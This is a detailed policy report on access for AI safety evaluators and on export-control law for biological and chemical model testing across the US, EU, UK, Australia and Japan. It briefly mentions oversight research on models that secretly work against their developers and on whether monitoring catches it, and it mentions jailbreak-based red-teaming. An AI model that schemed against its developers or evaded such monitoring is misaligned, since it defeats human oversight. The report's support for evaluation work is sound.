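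The Commission does not appear to have used Article 92 yet. In late August, the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, including questions about their use of external evaluators. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the office can proceed to an Article 92 evaluation if the answers are insufficient.

In early November, the European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, admitted that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The companies replied on 24 November. Bloomberg's sources expected formal investigations in December or January, but a Commission spokesperson said it had so far sent only requests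 for information, as Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* reports.

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, obtained Mythos 5 through negotiation. By May, the Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times about Mythos, and the Commission's spokesperson avoided saying whether it had asked for access. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* contrasts this with OpenAI, which offered the Commission its GPT-5.5 Cyber model unprompted.

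In late May, Anthropic proposed giving ENISA access to Mythos by adding the agency to Project Glasswing, a group of vetted organisations that may use the model only for defence, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos*. The two sides spent months negotiating the type and scope of access, and the June export order complicated the talks further. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September but did not get Mythos 5.1.

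By then, Article 92 had been enforceable for more than five weeks. This may have strengthened the Commission's bargaining position, but its spokesperson credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic. Access through Glasswing is narrower than an Article 92 evaluation because it is meant for finding and fixing software flaws.

### When the EU demands access and the US requires a licence

Suppose the AI Office demands access to an American model under Article 92, and BIS then sends the developer a letter like the one in June, requiring a licence before any foreign national uses the model. The developer must give the Office access by the deadline or risk a fine under EU law, but it may face civil or criminal penalties under US law if it does so without a licence.

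The Commission's regulation has no exception for foreign licence requirements. However, the Commission must consider all relevant facts and law when it sets a deadline, and it can grant an extension if the developer gives good reasons before the deadline expires. That flexibility might have been enough in June, when the order lasted 18 days, but it would not help much against an indefinite order.

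If the Commission asked only to query the model remotely, the developer could object, as critics of the June order did, that nothing was being exported. That objection would probably fail if the Commission asked for a copy of the weights.

Even a licence might not resolve the conflict. BIS could approve a few named European testers on condition that the developer records everything they do. But the Commission can require the developer to switch off logging and can object to any constraint that materially impedes the evaluation.

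Bringing the European experts to San Francisco would not have avoided the June order, which covered foreign nationals inside the United States. The Commission might instead appoint American citizens or permanent residents, whom that order left free to use the models. Its rules for appointing experts require independence and security checks but set no nationality test. Such experts would still be working for a foreign authority, however, and BIS could word its next letter to cover them.

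None of this has come before a court, and the Commission has not made a demand that conflicts with a US order. Nobody knows whether the Commission would excuse a developer because of a US prohibition, or at least lower its fine. The two sides would probably negotiate, as they did over Mythos 5. A developer that could satisfy neither government might have to keep the model off the EU market.

### Working inside the developer's office

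A private contract can give evaluators deep access if the developer is willing. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations whose staff will work as "embedded assessors". ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the assessment, the assessors may receive source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training).

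- Apollo Research will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. A second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring depends on further agreement.
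- Transluce has six weeks to review the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Both sides intend a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027.
- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

These projects are mostly about whether models behave as intended, not whether they can help somebody build a weapon. But a dangerous-capability evaluation could use the same arrangements, for example to find out when during training a model learned something dangerous about toxins.

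In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". The agreements fall short of that. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before having substantive conversations with employees not on an approved list, and that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж* reports that OpenAI may also restrict Apollo's access for security, technical or intellectual-property reasons.

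In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but criticises their role, pointing out that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Both criticisms seem fair, though access to checkpoints and training records is still far more than most outside testers get.

The EU may help to set a standard. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November, invites proposals for a January 2027 workshop on how much access embedded evaluators should have, how long they should stay and how to resolve disputes about scope.

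An embedded assessor with foreign staff has more to arrange than the London contractor with its remote account. The foreign staff need US permission to work in a San Francisco office for four months. Showing unpublished source code to a foreign national is a deemed export, so the developer must first classify the code and check each person's nationality and residence status, even if nobody turns out to need a licence. Sending the code to London is also an export, so staying there would not avoid the export rules.

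A team with at least one US citizen or permanent resident might be able to continue part of its work if an is-informed letter arrives halfway through.

### Should the home country test first?

The US administration wanted to go first so it could be sure that models were secure before companies shared them with partners such as the UK, according to Bloomberg. An unreleased model without safeguards is an attractive target for spies, and every additional tester is another place from which it could leak. The US government also has more power over an American developer than any foreign institute does, so it may make sense for the government to hear of a serious problem first.

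According to The Next Web's summary of his views, Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute thinks Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. From that perspective, foreign institutes that depend on early access to American models can seem to be trying to govern American technology from abroad.

The security argument is reasonable, but it is a better reason for careful handling than for a fixed order. AISI had already tested American models without their safeguards, and the reports of the September request do not mention a leak.

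Letting American testers go first may also leave foreign testers too little time. If American and British testers each needed 20 business days, testing in sequence would take about eight weeks and testing in parallel about four. A developer in a hurry to release is unlikely to wait, so "US first" could easily mean that AISI gets the model only after its release.

The loss would extend beyond Britain. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the decision on Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and said that AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. The two institutes' published budgets support his comparison. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that excluding allied institutes weakens the evidence governments would need in a shared crisis.

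Other countries also have to prepare their own defences. After the Zero Energy results, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to treat any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as out of date. It could give that advice two or three weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra's release because AISI had tested the model beforehand.

A short American head start with a published end date would address most of the security concern and still leave AISI time to test. The September request, as reported, had no such date.

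## Choosing the people for biological and chemical tests under US law

The developer in the hypothetical case can break US export law by letting the Canadian and Singaporean biologists read the model's answers, even though they will work in its San Francisco office and no file has to leave the building. If the Singaporean biologist reads output that describes an unpublished method for producing a listed pathogen, US law treats this as an export to Singapore. A licence to use the model, of the kind the Commerce Department demanded in June 2026, would not necessarily cover the model's answers.

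For each finding, the developer has to check whether the export rules control that kind of information and whether an exclusion applies. If the rules apply, whether a licence is needed depends largely on the reader's nationality, and an exception may remove the requirement.

### What counts as controlled information

A finding in biology or chemistry can fall under either of two sets of rules. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), administered by the State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC), control military items. In biology, as Bloomfield and colleagues explain, they cover agents specifically designed or modified for military purposes, and the "technical data" needed to design, develop, produce or operate them. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover a longer list of pathogens, toxins and chemicals that also have peaceful uses, and use the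 term "technology" for the know-how.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 742* of the EAR, which sets licence requirements by type of item, covers know-how for producing or disposing of listed pathogens and toxins, and chemical weapons precursors. It also covers know-how for some of the equipment used to make them.

Much of what a model produces in a test falls outside both sets of rules. Scores and refusals are not know-how. The ITAR exclude general scientific principles, and the EAR's "technology" covers information necessary to develop, produce or use a listed item, according to Bloomfield and colleagues. A confidently worded but wrong protocol is hardly necessary for any of those purposes. However, the developer may not know that the protocol is wrong until an expert has checked it, and the best expert may be foreign.

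If the developer cannot tell whether something is on the US Munitions List, which determines what the ITAR cover, it can ask the State Department for a determination under section 120.4, reproduced by Lexaris. Requesting a determination for every transcript would be impractical.

Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* points out that both definitions depend on what the information can be used for, regardless of whether a person or a machine produced it.

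The Law Reform Institute, a US organisation that works on AI policy, tested whether models produce such information. Its testers worked with an expert who had analysed for DDTC whether items fall under the ITAR. They asked publicly available models from four leading American developers straightforward questions about several categories of military item, without jailbreaks. Every model produced information that would probably count as ITAR technical data in at least one category.

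The Institute has not disclosed the categories, to avoid giving anyone a guide, so the tests may not have included biological agents at all. Nobody built anything to check whether the answers were correct, and DDTC did not rule on any of them. Two of the Institute's staff also wrote with Bloomfield in favour of changing the rules, so the Institute has a position in the debate. But the tests only put plain questions to public models, and a specialist questioning an unreleased model with its safeguards off would presumably learn more.

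When a foreign tester asks a question and a model answers, it is not obvious who the exporter is. Just Security argues that it is the developer, which decides who gets access and what safeguards to apply. Civil liability for export violations is strict, so the developer could owe a penalty for an answer it neither wanted nor expected, and a jailbreak would not automatically excuse it. This is awkward for red-teaming, because the developer has asked the tester to jailbreak the model. Neither agency has confirmed that the developer is the exporter, but it is hard to think of a better candidate.

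Violating the EAR can bring a fine of $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, and up to 20 years in prison, according to *Using Export Controls to Reduce Biorisk*, a lawyer's post on the Effective Altruism Forum from about 2022. The government raises the civil maximum with inflation, so the current figure will be higher. The fixed sum matters more for a transcript that nobody sold, because its transaction value may be zero. The Arms Export Control Act, the statute behind the ITAR, allows civil penalties as well as up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million for each wilful violation.

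### Published facts and new combinations

Both sets of rules exclude information that the public already has, but they define it differently. The EAR excludes unrestricted information, including the contents of public websites. The ITAR's "public domain" depends on particular channels, such as bookshops, public libraries, and university research of a kind that researchers ordinarily publish. A protocol on somebody's website could therefore be free to share under the EAR but have a doubtful status under the ITAR.

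A model's answer does not count as published just because the public can use the model. As Just Security explains, the model generates each answer only for the person who asked. Before release, the model itself is also confidential, so the developer has to show that the information in a transcript was already public elsewhere.

This is easy when the model repeats a textbook. But suppose three papers each describe part of a process, and the model takes a step from each, identifies conditions that suit all three steps, and fills a gap that none of the papers addressed. The complete method may count as new controlled information because nobody could have looked it up, even though all three papers are public.

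A developer could reply that a competent biologist might have assembled the same information in a library. That argument is good if the model only did some tidying, but it weakens as the model contributes more, and the purpose of the test is to find out how much the model contributes. The exclusion therefore works best for the least worrying results. Testers can freely share answers that add nothing to the literature, but they probably need a licence to discuss answers that add a lot with a foreign colleague.

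If every item in an answer key cites a public paper, and the key adds nothing of its own, the developer can use those citations to defend giving the key to both biologists on the first day. If the subject is military, the developer should check the ITAR's list of channels separately.

The exclusion for fundamental research will rarely help a developer, because it covers research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly, and developers usually keep the dangerous parts of a pre-release test confidential. A university partner that was free to publish everything might qualify, but few developers would allow that in this field, and few responsible universities would want to publish everything.

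### Which nationality counts

The EAR and the ITAR have different rules for a person with more than one nationality. For the EAR, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* counts telling a foreign person something in the United States as an export to her "most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency". Section 120.50 of the ITAR, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, counts it as an export to every country where she "has held or holds citizenship or holds permanent residency".

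Suppose the Singaporean biologist became a permanent resident of Canada last year. The EAR now treat her as Canadian, which removes most of her licensing problems for biology, but the ITAR treat anything she learns as an export to both Singapore and Canada.

If the Canadian was born in China and later gave up his Chinese citizenship, the EAR treat a release to him as an export only to Canada. The ITAR also treat it as an export to China, which is under a US arms embargo, so the developer would find it very hard to get a licence.

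In February 2022, the State Department proposed dropping former nationality from the ITAR test. It had concluded from experience that a person's former citizenship of a country should not automatically make a release to them an export to that country, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Regulations to Be Amended*. Holland & Knight (2025) reported in September that DDTC still planned to make the change through an interim final rule. Until a developer has checked the current wording of section 120.50, it is safer to count former citizenships.

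According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, the deemed-export rule does not apply to people born abroad who are US citizens, green-card holders or certain protected people, including refugees and people with asylum. It still applies to students, tourists and visiting researchers. A work visa therefore does not exempt its holder, regardless of how long they have lived in the US.

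The developer has to ask its testers for this information, and for ITAR subjects it has to ask about past citizenships too. Employers worry about asking, and one questioner in the Bureau of Industry and Security's guidance believed that equal-employment rules forbade it. The developer should take employment-law advice on the wording and collect the answers early enough to avoid delaying a test.

A release doesn't require a document. Boston College's guide for its researchers, *Key Definitions*, also lists oral briefings, demonstrations and site visits. If an American tester describes a dangerous result at a meeting, the tester has released it to everyone in the room.

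### What the two biologists may see

Bloomfield and colleagues describe the Australia Group as 43 members, including most Western allies, that cooperate to stop the spread of chemical and biological weapons. Canada is a member but Singapore is not, which largely explains why the EAR's rules differ for the two biologists. In the table, each biologist has only ever held one nationality and has no green card or protected status.

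| | An unpublished method for producing a listed pathogen (EAR) | An unpublished method for adapting an agent for military use (ITAR) |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian biologist | Usually no licence. For either of two listed toxins, he needs one from BIS | Needs authorisation from DDTC, because the ITAR's exemption for Canada leaves out biological agents |
| Singaporean biologist | Needs a licence from BIS unless an exception fits | Needs authorisation from DDTC |

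The same pattern holds for the listed precursor chemicals. Know-how for producing them generally needs no licence for an Australia Group member but does for Singapore. Know-how for producing the two toxins needs a licence for every destination, including Canada. This is the main risk with the Canadian, because a developer that has only checked whether Canada belongs to the Group could easily miss it.

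License Exception GOV does not cover the Singaporean biologist, whom a company has hired to help it decide whether to release a product. The exception lets a US exporter share controlled technology with a foreign ministry or agency, or an international organisation, that is working with the United States or an allied government on biodefence or on stopping the spread of weapons. The recipient must use the technology for official, non-commercial purposes. The exception might apply to a Singaporean government laboratory testing the model as part of a joint biodefence programme, but the laboratory's staff could not then use the material for the developer's commercial work.

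She will therefore probably need a licence. BIS reviews each application individually and must refuse it if the export would make a "material contribution" to chemical or biological weapons. It considers what the recipient will do with the information, whether she can store it securely, what assurances she gives, and her country's export controls and weapons record. The application should therefore explain that she will read transcripts in a locked room in San Francisco and take nothing home. The purpose of the test should count in her favour. But the more useful the model's answer would be to a weapons maker, the more it looks like a material contribution, so the developer may have the most trouble getting a licence for the finding on which it most needs her opinion.

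A first licence can take a month or more, so even a test of 20 working days will probably end before the licence arrives unless the developer applies in advance. The biologist might need authorisations from both BIS and DDTC, and somebody may have to work out which agency is responsible before applying to either.

The same problem arises after the test, because engineers who repair a weak safeguard usually need to see the answer that got past it, and some of them will also be foreign nationals.

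### The rule against helping weapons programmes

Section 744.6 of the EAR restricts what U.S. persons may do to help weapons programmes anywhere in the world. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the "support" it prohibits includes making a shipment easier and performing any service that may assist the weapons work. Because the rule covers conduct, it applies even when all the information involved is public or the reader is permitted to receive it.

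The term "U.S. person" in this rule covers citizens, permanent residents and American companies wherever they are, as well as anyone physically in the United States. Both biologists are therefore U.S. persons while they are in the San Francisco office, even though they count as foreigners there under the deemed-export rule.

Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that a tester who gets a model to describe how to modify a pathogen for a weapon has not assisted in the design of one, and there are good reasons to agree. The rule concerns weapons work that somebody is doing or intends to do, and an ordinary test involves no such person to support. The tester must also know that her service may assist weapons work, and her purpose is to make such help harder to get.

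The weakness of this argument is the word "may", because an account of how a model can help with a weapon could assist somebody who later obtained it. The rule also does not mention good faith. A test run entirely by Americans might avoid the question, since CSET says activities wholly inside the United States, with no foreign persons involved, fall outside both the EAR and the ITAR. However, Bloomfield and colleagues read the prohibition as also covering services performed inside the country. BIS could settle the matter with a short statement but does not appear to have made one.

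A developer can reduce the risk by recording why it is running the test, checking who will receive the results and investigating anything odd about them. In its related rules on exports for weapons use, BIS treats an exporter as knowing about a weapons use if that use was highly probable or if the exporter avoided finding out. A developer that has taken these steps will therefore be in a much better position than one that only meant well.

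The ITAR similarly restrict "defense services". An American needs authorisation before helping or training a foreign person to develop, produce or use a military item, even if the underlying AI technology is uncontrolled. Asking a foreign biologist to judge a model's answer is not obviously training her to make a weapon, but explaining to her the corrections that would make a military agent work comes much closer.

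### Putting a team together

The simplest lawful team consists only of citizens, permanent residents and people with protected status. It needs no deemed-export licence, so it can start at once, and it can include many people who trained abroad. But it excludes other foreign specialists. The developer may then release a model believing that it failed a task, when a better biologist would have seen that it almost succeeded.

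Licences that last several years suit a developer that tests one model after another. Both BIS and DDTC can authorise repeated disclosures to named foreign recipients, so the developer waits the month only once. But the developer has to describe the information before the model produces it. It can apply for a category, such as methods for producing listed pathogens, but an answer outside that category will need separate permission. Because the licence names its recipients, the developer cannot simply call in a replacement if the Singaporean biologist falls ill.

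A technology control plan controls who can see what information. Universities, national laboratories and defence companies already use such plans. Just Security suggests that an AI developer's plan should include logs of everything staff ask internal models, personnel screening, digital and physical security, training and regular audits. The plan is as necessary for the developer's existing foreign staff as for the visiting biologists, since anyone who uses an unreleased model without safeguards could get a controlled answer by accident. A plan helps prevent unlicensed disclosures and records any that occur, but it does not replace a licence.

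Plans work better for benchmarks than for live conversations. In a benchmark, a U.S. person can read the answers first and pass on only those the rules do not control. In a live conversation, the biologist sees each answer as it appears, so any deemed export has already happened before a lawyer can review the answer. Having a U.S. person screen each answer first would slow the conversation badly. Just Security says that classifying information typically takes hours of expert work. If each answer took two hours, a 20-question conversation would take 40 hours.

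The developer can also limit what the foreign biologists do without leaving a dangerous subject untested. The biologists could write questions from public literature and their own knowledge, while U.S. persons run the questions and grade the answers with a key the biologists helped to prepare. The biologists receive no export when they write down what they already know. They could receive the scores and perhaps a general description of the model's errors. This works reasonably well for short questions but poorly for red-teaming, because the biologists cannot follow up on answers they have not read.

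The developer can also involve her by asking the model to engineer a harmless organism. Everybody can see the result, as long as the methods are not themselves controlled. Success suggests, but does not prove, that the model could do the same with a dangerous organism, so the developer would still want U.S. persons to test the dangerous version.

For the hypothetical case, a mixture is probably best:

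- The Canadian takes part in live sessions on listed pathogens, with the two toxins and all military subjects left out. He stops and reports if the model strays into either, although by then he may already have seen something he should not have.
- The Singaporean writes questions and works on harmless organisms while the developer applies for a licence of several years in her name.
- U.S. persons cover the military subjects and the two toxins. The developer asks DDTC for authorisation only if they cannot judge the answers without foreign help.

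The developer should not drop a subject from testing just because of the right expert's nationality. Bloomfield and colleagues worry that developers will do this when a release date is close, and outsiders may be unable to tell a subject that a model handled safely from one that nobody tested.

### Proposals for an easier route

In an October 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI asked the government to remove what it called regulatory roadblocks to safety testing. Lehane (2025), writing for the company, proposed that BIS and DDTC either issue general authorisations for exports and deemed exports in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and other sensitive safety work, or confirm that companies need no authorisation. He wanted companies to be able to work with "vetted personnel" without a long licence process, but did not say who would vet them or which nationalities would qualify.

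The more detailed proposal by Bloomfield and colleagues starts with guidance, which the agencies could issue without writing new regulations. The agencies would use it to explain which licences suit these tests, guarantee response times for applications, and confirm that a genuine evaluation does not need a licence under the rule on supporting weapons programmes.

They would then create an exception in the EAR and a matching exemption in the ITAR, so that approved organisations could test with foreign specialists without applying for each one. The conditions might include:

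- limiting the foreign testers to certain low-risk countries
- screening staff and following the organisation's own biosecurity rules
- keeping records of each evaluation for the government
- submitting to periodic audits.

The exceptions would also cover work on safeguards after a test. They would help the Singaporean biologist only if the agencies considered Singapore low-risk. If the agencies copied the Australia Group's membership as their low-risk list, the new EAR exception would mostly help people who already need no licence, and the ITAR exemption would make the bigger difference.

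One objection to relaxing the rules is that the threat of liability gives developers a reason to test. If a released model tells foreign users how to make a listed pathogen, the developer may have committed repeated deemed exports. A company that takes this risk seriously will want to find the problem before its customers do. Bloomfield and colleagues accept the point and want the agencies to preserve the incentive.

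The law gives companies some incentive not to test. A company that tests a model, finds controlled information and releases the model anyway creates evidence that it knew, which could turn a civil violation into a criminal one. A company that never tested faces less of this risk, but the incentive is weaker than it looks because a prosecutor could argue that the company deliberately avoided finding out. An exception limited to testing and repairs would reduce this problem without excusing a careless release. OpenAI's broader wording, which covers "other safety work", would need a clear limit to do the same.

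Neither agency appears to have adopted any of this by early December 2026. DDTC has changed or proposed changing the ITAR several times since OpenAI's submission, mostly for unrelated reasons. In January it finalised a rule on its exemption for Britain and Australia (DLA Piper, 2026), which helps neither biologist. In June the State Department (2026) proposed simpler reporting of fees and political contributions in arms sales, and in August it revised its rules on protective equipment for aircraft. A proposal reported in October would ease defence export controls, but it does not change which licence a tester needs today.

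The White House has been more active on biology itself. *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a Congressional Research Service overview for Congress updated on 16 November, covers a July policy on high-risk research and a November policy on screening orders for synthetic DNA. It mentions no relief from export rules for testing AI models. The July policy prohibits purely computational research only when an "entity of concern" is involved, such as one from a country of concern. A developer choosing outside biologists should therefore check their employers and funders as well as their nationalities.

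## Running the same tests in Britain, the EU and other allied countries

Moving a biological or chemical test out of the United States helps a foreign team testing a foreign model, but rarely helps a team testing an American model. Britain and the EU have no equivalent of the US deemed-export rule that applies in ordinary cases, so a Singaporean biologist in London can usually read a dangerous answer without a British licence. She may still need a US licence if the answer came from a model in San Francisco. Emailing the answer out of the country can be harder from London or Paris than from California.

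### Sending know-how abroad

*The Export Control Order 2008* (UK Government, 2008), in its July 2024 version, requires a licence to send military technology out of Britain electronically. For know-how that also has civilian uses, the main rule is in a regulation that Britain kept from EU law. The UK version requires a licence to export anything on a list called Annex I.

Describing the know-how in an email or phone call counts as an export, and so does making it available electronically to somebody abroad. If the London contractor gives a colleague in Singapore access to a folder of transcripts, that is probably an export even if the colleague never opens it. BIS, by contrast, does not count potential access alone as a release.

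The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021) defines electronic exports in nearly the same words. It also applies in Northern Ireland, so a contractor in Belfast would follow it instead of the British text. An email from Paris to Berlin is not an export and usually needs no licence, except for a separate list of sensitive items and some items on their way out of the EU.

The EU's Annex I changed on 20 November 2026. *Check your material master* (2026), a guide from the export-software company AEB, describes additions mainly in semiconductors, electronics, materials and aerospace. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation correcting certain language versions of Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2026) is meant to fix errors in eight of them, including the Dutch and Swedish. Testers using an old copy should replace it.

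Annex I controls apply to exports to every destination, even close allies. Under US rules, an unpublished method for producing a listed pathogen can usually be sent from San Francisco to London without a licence, but sending it back requires British authorisation. A contractor could easily overlook this requirement when returning its results to the client.

A general licence, which any exporter can use on fixed conditions, may make this a formality. According to a summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the EU's general authorisations cover some exports to ten countries: Britain, the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia, New Zealand, Switzerland, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. Singapore is not among them. Britain also has general licences, but the contractor must confirm that one covers both the item and the destination before sending anything.

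Without a general licence, a French contractor must apply in France, even if another member state would process the application faster. Each member state sets its own processing time. An individual licence normally lasts up to two years, so it could cover several tests.

Australia requires a permit to supply know-how on its Defence and Strategic Goods List to someone abroad, and emailing plans counts as supply, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. The Australian Department of Defence says most transfers to Britain and the United States have been exempt since 1 September 2024. A developer must still check whether the exemption covers the biological or chemical item in question.

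The sender must also notify the Australian authorities before each transfer, according to the University of Queensland's *Important changes to export controls*. This is manageable for a finished report but awkward for a live session between Sydney and London, because nobody knows beforehand what the model will output.

Japan's Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act requires residents to have a licence to transfer controlled technology overseas. The trade ministry, METI, administers this rule.

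### Sharing it with foreigners inside the country

In Britain, the contractor can normally show a listed method to the Singaporean biologist at its London office, and her nationality makes no difference. UK Government guidance classes face-to-face conversation as a non-electronic transfer, and the Order restricts such transfers only if they are linked to weapons of mass destruction.

The biologist may fly home and explain the method at a whiteboard without a British licence, because the dual-use regulation does not apply when passing on technology involves a person crossing the border. But she would need a licence to explain it over the phone from London, or to carry it home on her laptop, since the Order counts a storage device holding controlled know-how as controlled goods.

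The EU's rule depends on residence, not nationality. It covers "technical assistance", including advice and training, given to a resident of a non-EU country who is temporarily in the EU. The provider needs a licence only if the authorities have told them about a weapons use or certain military uses, or if the provider reported knowing of such a use and the authorities then decided to require a licence. Assistance to residents of a group of friendly countries is exempt.

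The exemption therefore covers a visiting Canadian but not a visiting Singaporean. This rule does not apply to a Singaporean who lives in Paris. Member states can adopt stricter rules, so the contractor must also check French law.

Australia has moved closer to the American approach. Since 1 March 2025, it has been an offence to supply listed technology without a permit to a "non-exempt foreign person" inside the country. The Australian Department of Defence's *Rules for supplying DSGL technology within Australia* (2024) describes such a person as someone from a country not on the government's Foreign Country List who has no recognised security clearance. A clearance from Australia, Britain, the United States, Canada or New Zealand can qualify. Before letting the Singaporean biologist read answers in Sydney, a developer would have to check whether her country is on the list and whether she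 holds a recognised clearance.

Japan's rule depends on who influences a person. Showing controlled technology to a non-resident in Japan requires a licence. Until 1 May 2022, a foreign scientist who had become a resident had the same status as any other resident. The licence requirement now also covers residents in certain categories, including Japanese citizens, according to the University of Tsukuba's guidance for its staff (2022).

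The categories include people controlled by a foreign government or company, people under a foreign government's substantial economic influence, and people acting in Japan on a foreign government's instructions. According to METI (2025), the organisation sharing the technology must check whether the recipient falls into any of these categories.

A Japanese laboratory may therefore need no licence to share controlled results with a Singaporean who lives in Tokyo and works only for a Japanese university, but it does need one to share them with a Japanese citizen acting for a foreign government. The San Francisco developer is a foreign company, so the laboratory might also need a licence to show its controlled results to a biologist the developer employs in Tokyo.

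### Research and public information

The British Order exempts "basic scientific research" from its controls on military technology and on technology in Britain's own additional list. To qualify, the work must be done mainly to gain new knowledge of fundamental principles, and not primarily for a specific practical aim. The EU and British dual-use lists have their own notes on basic research. A test that helps a developer decide whether to release a model has a practical aim, so it probably doesn't qualify. A university study of how models represent proteins might.

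The Order's definition, unlike the American one, does not depend on publication, so a physicist who keeps her basic research secret can still use the exemption. The exclusion in the Australian Government's *Defence Trade Controls Amendment Act 2024* (2024) covers applied as well as basic research, but only if the researchers intend to publish the results or would ordinarily share them broadly. The research must also be free of any disclosure restriction connected with the security or defence of Australia or another country.

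That second condition is a serious obstacle for dangerous-capability evaluations. Suppose a Melbourne university tests a model and plans to publish everything except the methods that would help a terrorist. Withholding those methods is responsible, but it is the kind of restriction that can take the work outside the exclusion.

The exclusion for public information is more useful to testers. Britain defines this as information available without restrictions on further dissemination, and copyright doesn't count as a restriction. The EU's technical-assistance rule also excludes public information. Japan excludes papers and catalogues that anyone can obtain, according to the Japanese vendor TIMEWELL. An answer key that only repeats published papers is therefore relatively easy to share, but a new method that the model has assembled from several papers raises the same doubt as in the United States.

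### When somebody may want a weapon

Britain imposes stricter rules when a weapons use is known or suspected. Anyone who knows, or has been told by the government, that know-how is intended for weapons of mass destruction needs a licence to pass it to someone abroad, even face to face. They also need a licence to pass it on within Britain if they know it may be used abroad. Someone who only has grounds to suspect such a use for an unlisted item needs a licence to email it abroad unless reasonable enquiries have settled the doubt.

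Under a separate rule on technical assistance, anyone in Britain needs a licence to help a person abroad make, maintain or use something that the helper knows is intended for such weapons. The exception for public information does not apply to this rule, so advice drawn entirely from published papers can still be illegal. The main EU rules are less strict about suspected weapons uses, requiring a licence on suspicion alone only where a member state has chosen to add that requirement. An exporter who knows of a weapons use must report it, and the national authority decides whether to require a licence.

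A good-faith tester seems safer under the British and EU rules than under the American rule against services that "may assist" a weapons programme. The British and EU rules depend on what somebody intends to do with the information, and nobody in an ordinary test intends to make a weapon. But both define the relevant uses to include the "detection" and "identification" of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A laboratory that wants the transcript to design a detector for biological attacks therefore fits the literal definition, even though its purpose is protective. A contractor who knows of such a plan should ask the licensing authority first.

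The British rules also apply to British people abroad. A British biologist who joins the test in San Francisco may not give technical assistance to a weapons programme, just as she could not in London.

Government staff also face this risk. The Order's rule on suspected weapons use binds the Crown, and so presumably AISI. The Crown cannot be prosecuted for breaking the rule, but its staff are still subject to it.

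| | Sending listed know-how abroad electronically | Sharing it with foreigners inside the country | Research and public information | Known or suspected weapons use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Licence for every destination; a general licence may be available | Normally no licence, whatever the person's nationality | Exempts public information and basic research | Licence if the sender knows or the government has said so; enquiries if the sender suspects |
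| EU | Licence for every destination outside the EU; general authorisation for some exports to ten countries | Normally no licence; stricter for some visitors if there is a weapons use | Exempts public information and basic research | Licence if the authority has said so; report if the exporter knows; some states add suspicion |
| Australia | Permit, with most transfers to the UK and US exempt after notification | Permit unless the person's country or security clearance exempts them | Excludes research intended for publication and free of security restrictions | Check separately before testing |
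| Japan | Licence | Licence for non-residents and for residents under strong foreign influence | Excludes public information | Check separately before testing |

### Why American law still applies

American know-how remains subject to US export rules when it reaches London. Under the EAR, sending it from Britain to Singapore is a "re-export", and whether it needs a licence depends largely on the same factors as an export from California. Showing it to a Singaporean in London can also count as a re-export to Singapore. For military know-how, the ITAR generally require permission from the State Department before anybody passes it on.

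How far this applies to a test depends on where the information comes from. If the model runs in San Francisco and the contractor reads its answers in London, the answers come from the United States, and the contractor should treat any controlled know-how in them as American. If the developer sends the weights to London and the model runs there, the answers are produced in Britain, and it is less clear that they are American technology, although the weights certainly are.

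Testing a French model on French servers is legally simple, provided nobody adds American material. Using an unpublished answer key from a laboratory in Boston, for example, would make American law apply.

Some US law also applies to American testers abroad. A US citizen or green-card holder on the London team is still bound by the EAR's rule against supporting weapons programmes. Her presence does not turn a French model's answers into American technology, and does not by itself mean that an ordinary test needs a licence. A team that removes her to avoid US law may lose a good biologist for very little legal benefit.

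Britain, Australia and the United States exempt one another from some export controls on military items. The exemptions also cover re-exports and transfers within the group, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Defence Trade Controls Amendment Act 2024* (2024). They could help the contractor send military findings to Sydney, but not to Paris or Singapore.

### The London contractor's transcript

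Suppose the contractor's transcript contains an unpublished method for producing a listed pathogen, and the contractor wants to email the transcript to a colleague in Paris and then to another in Singapore.

The email to Paris is an export under British law, so the contractor needs either its own licence or a general licence that covers the email. Except for the two listed toxins, American law usually requires nothing more for France, which, like Canada, belongs to the Australia Group.

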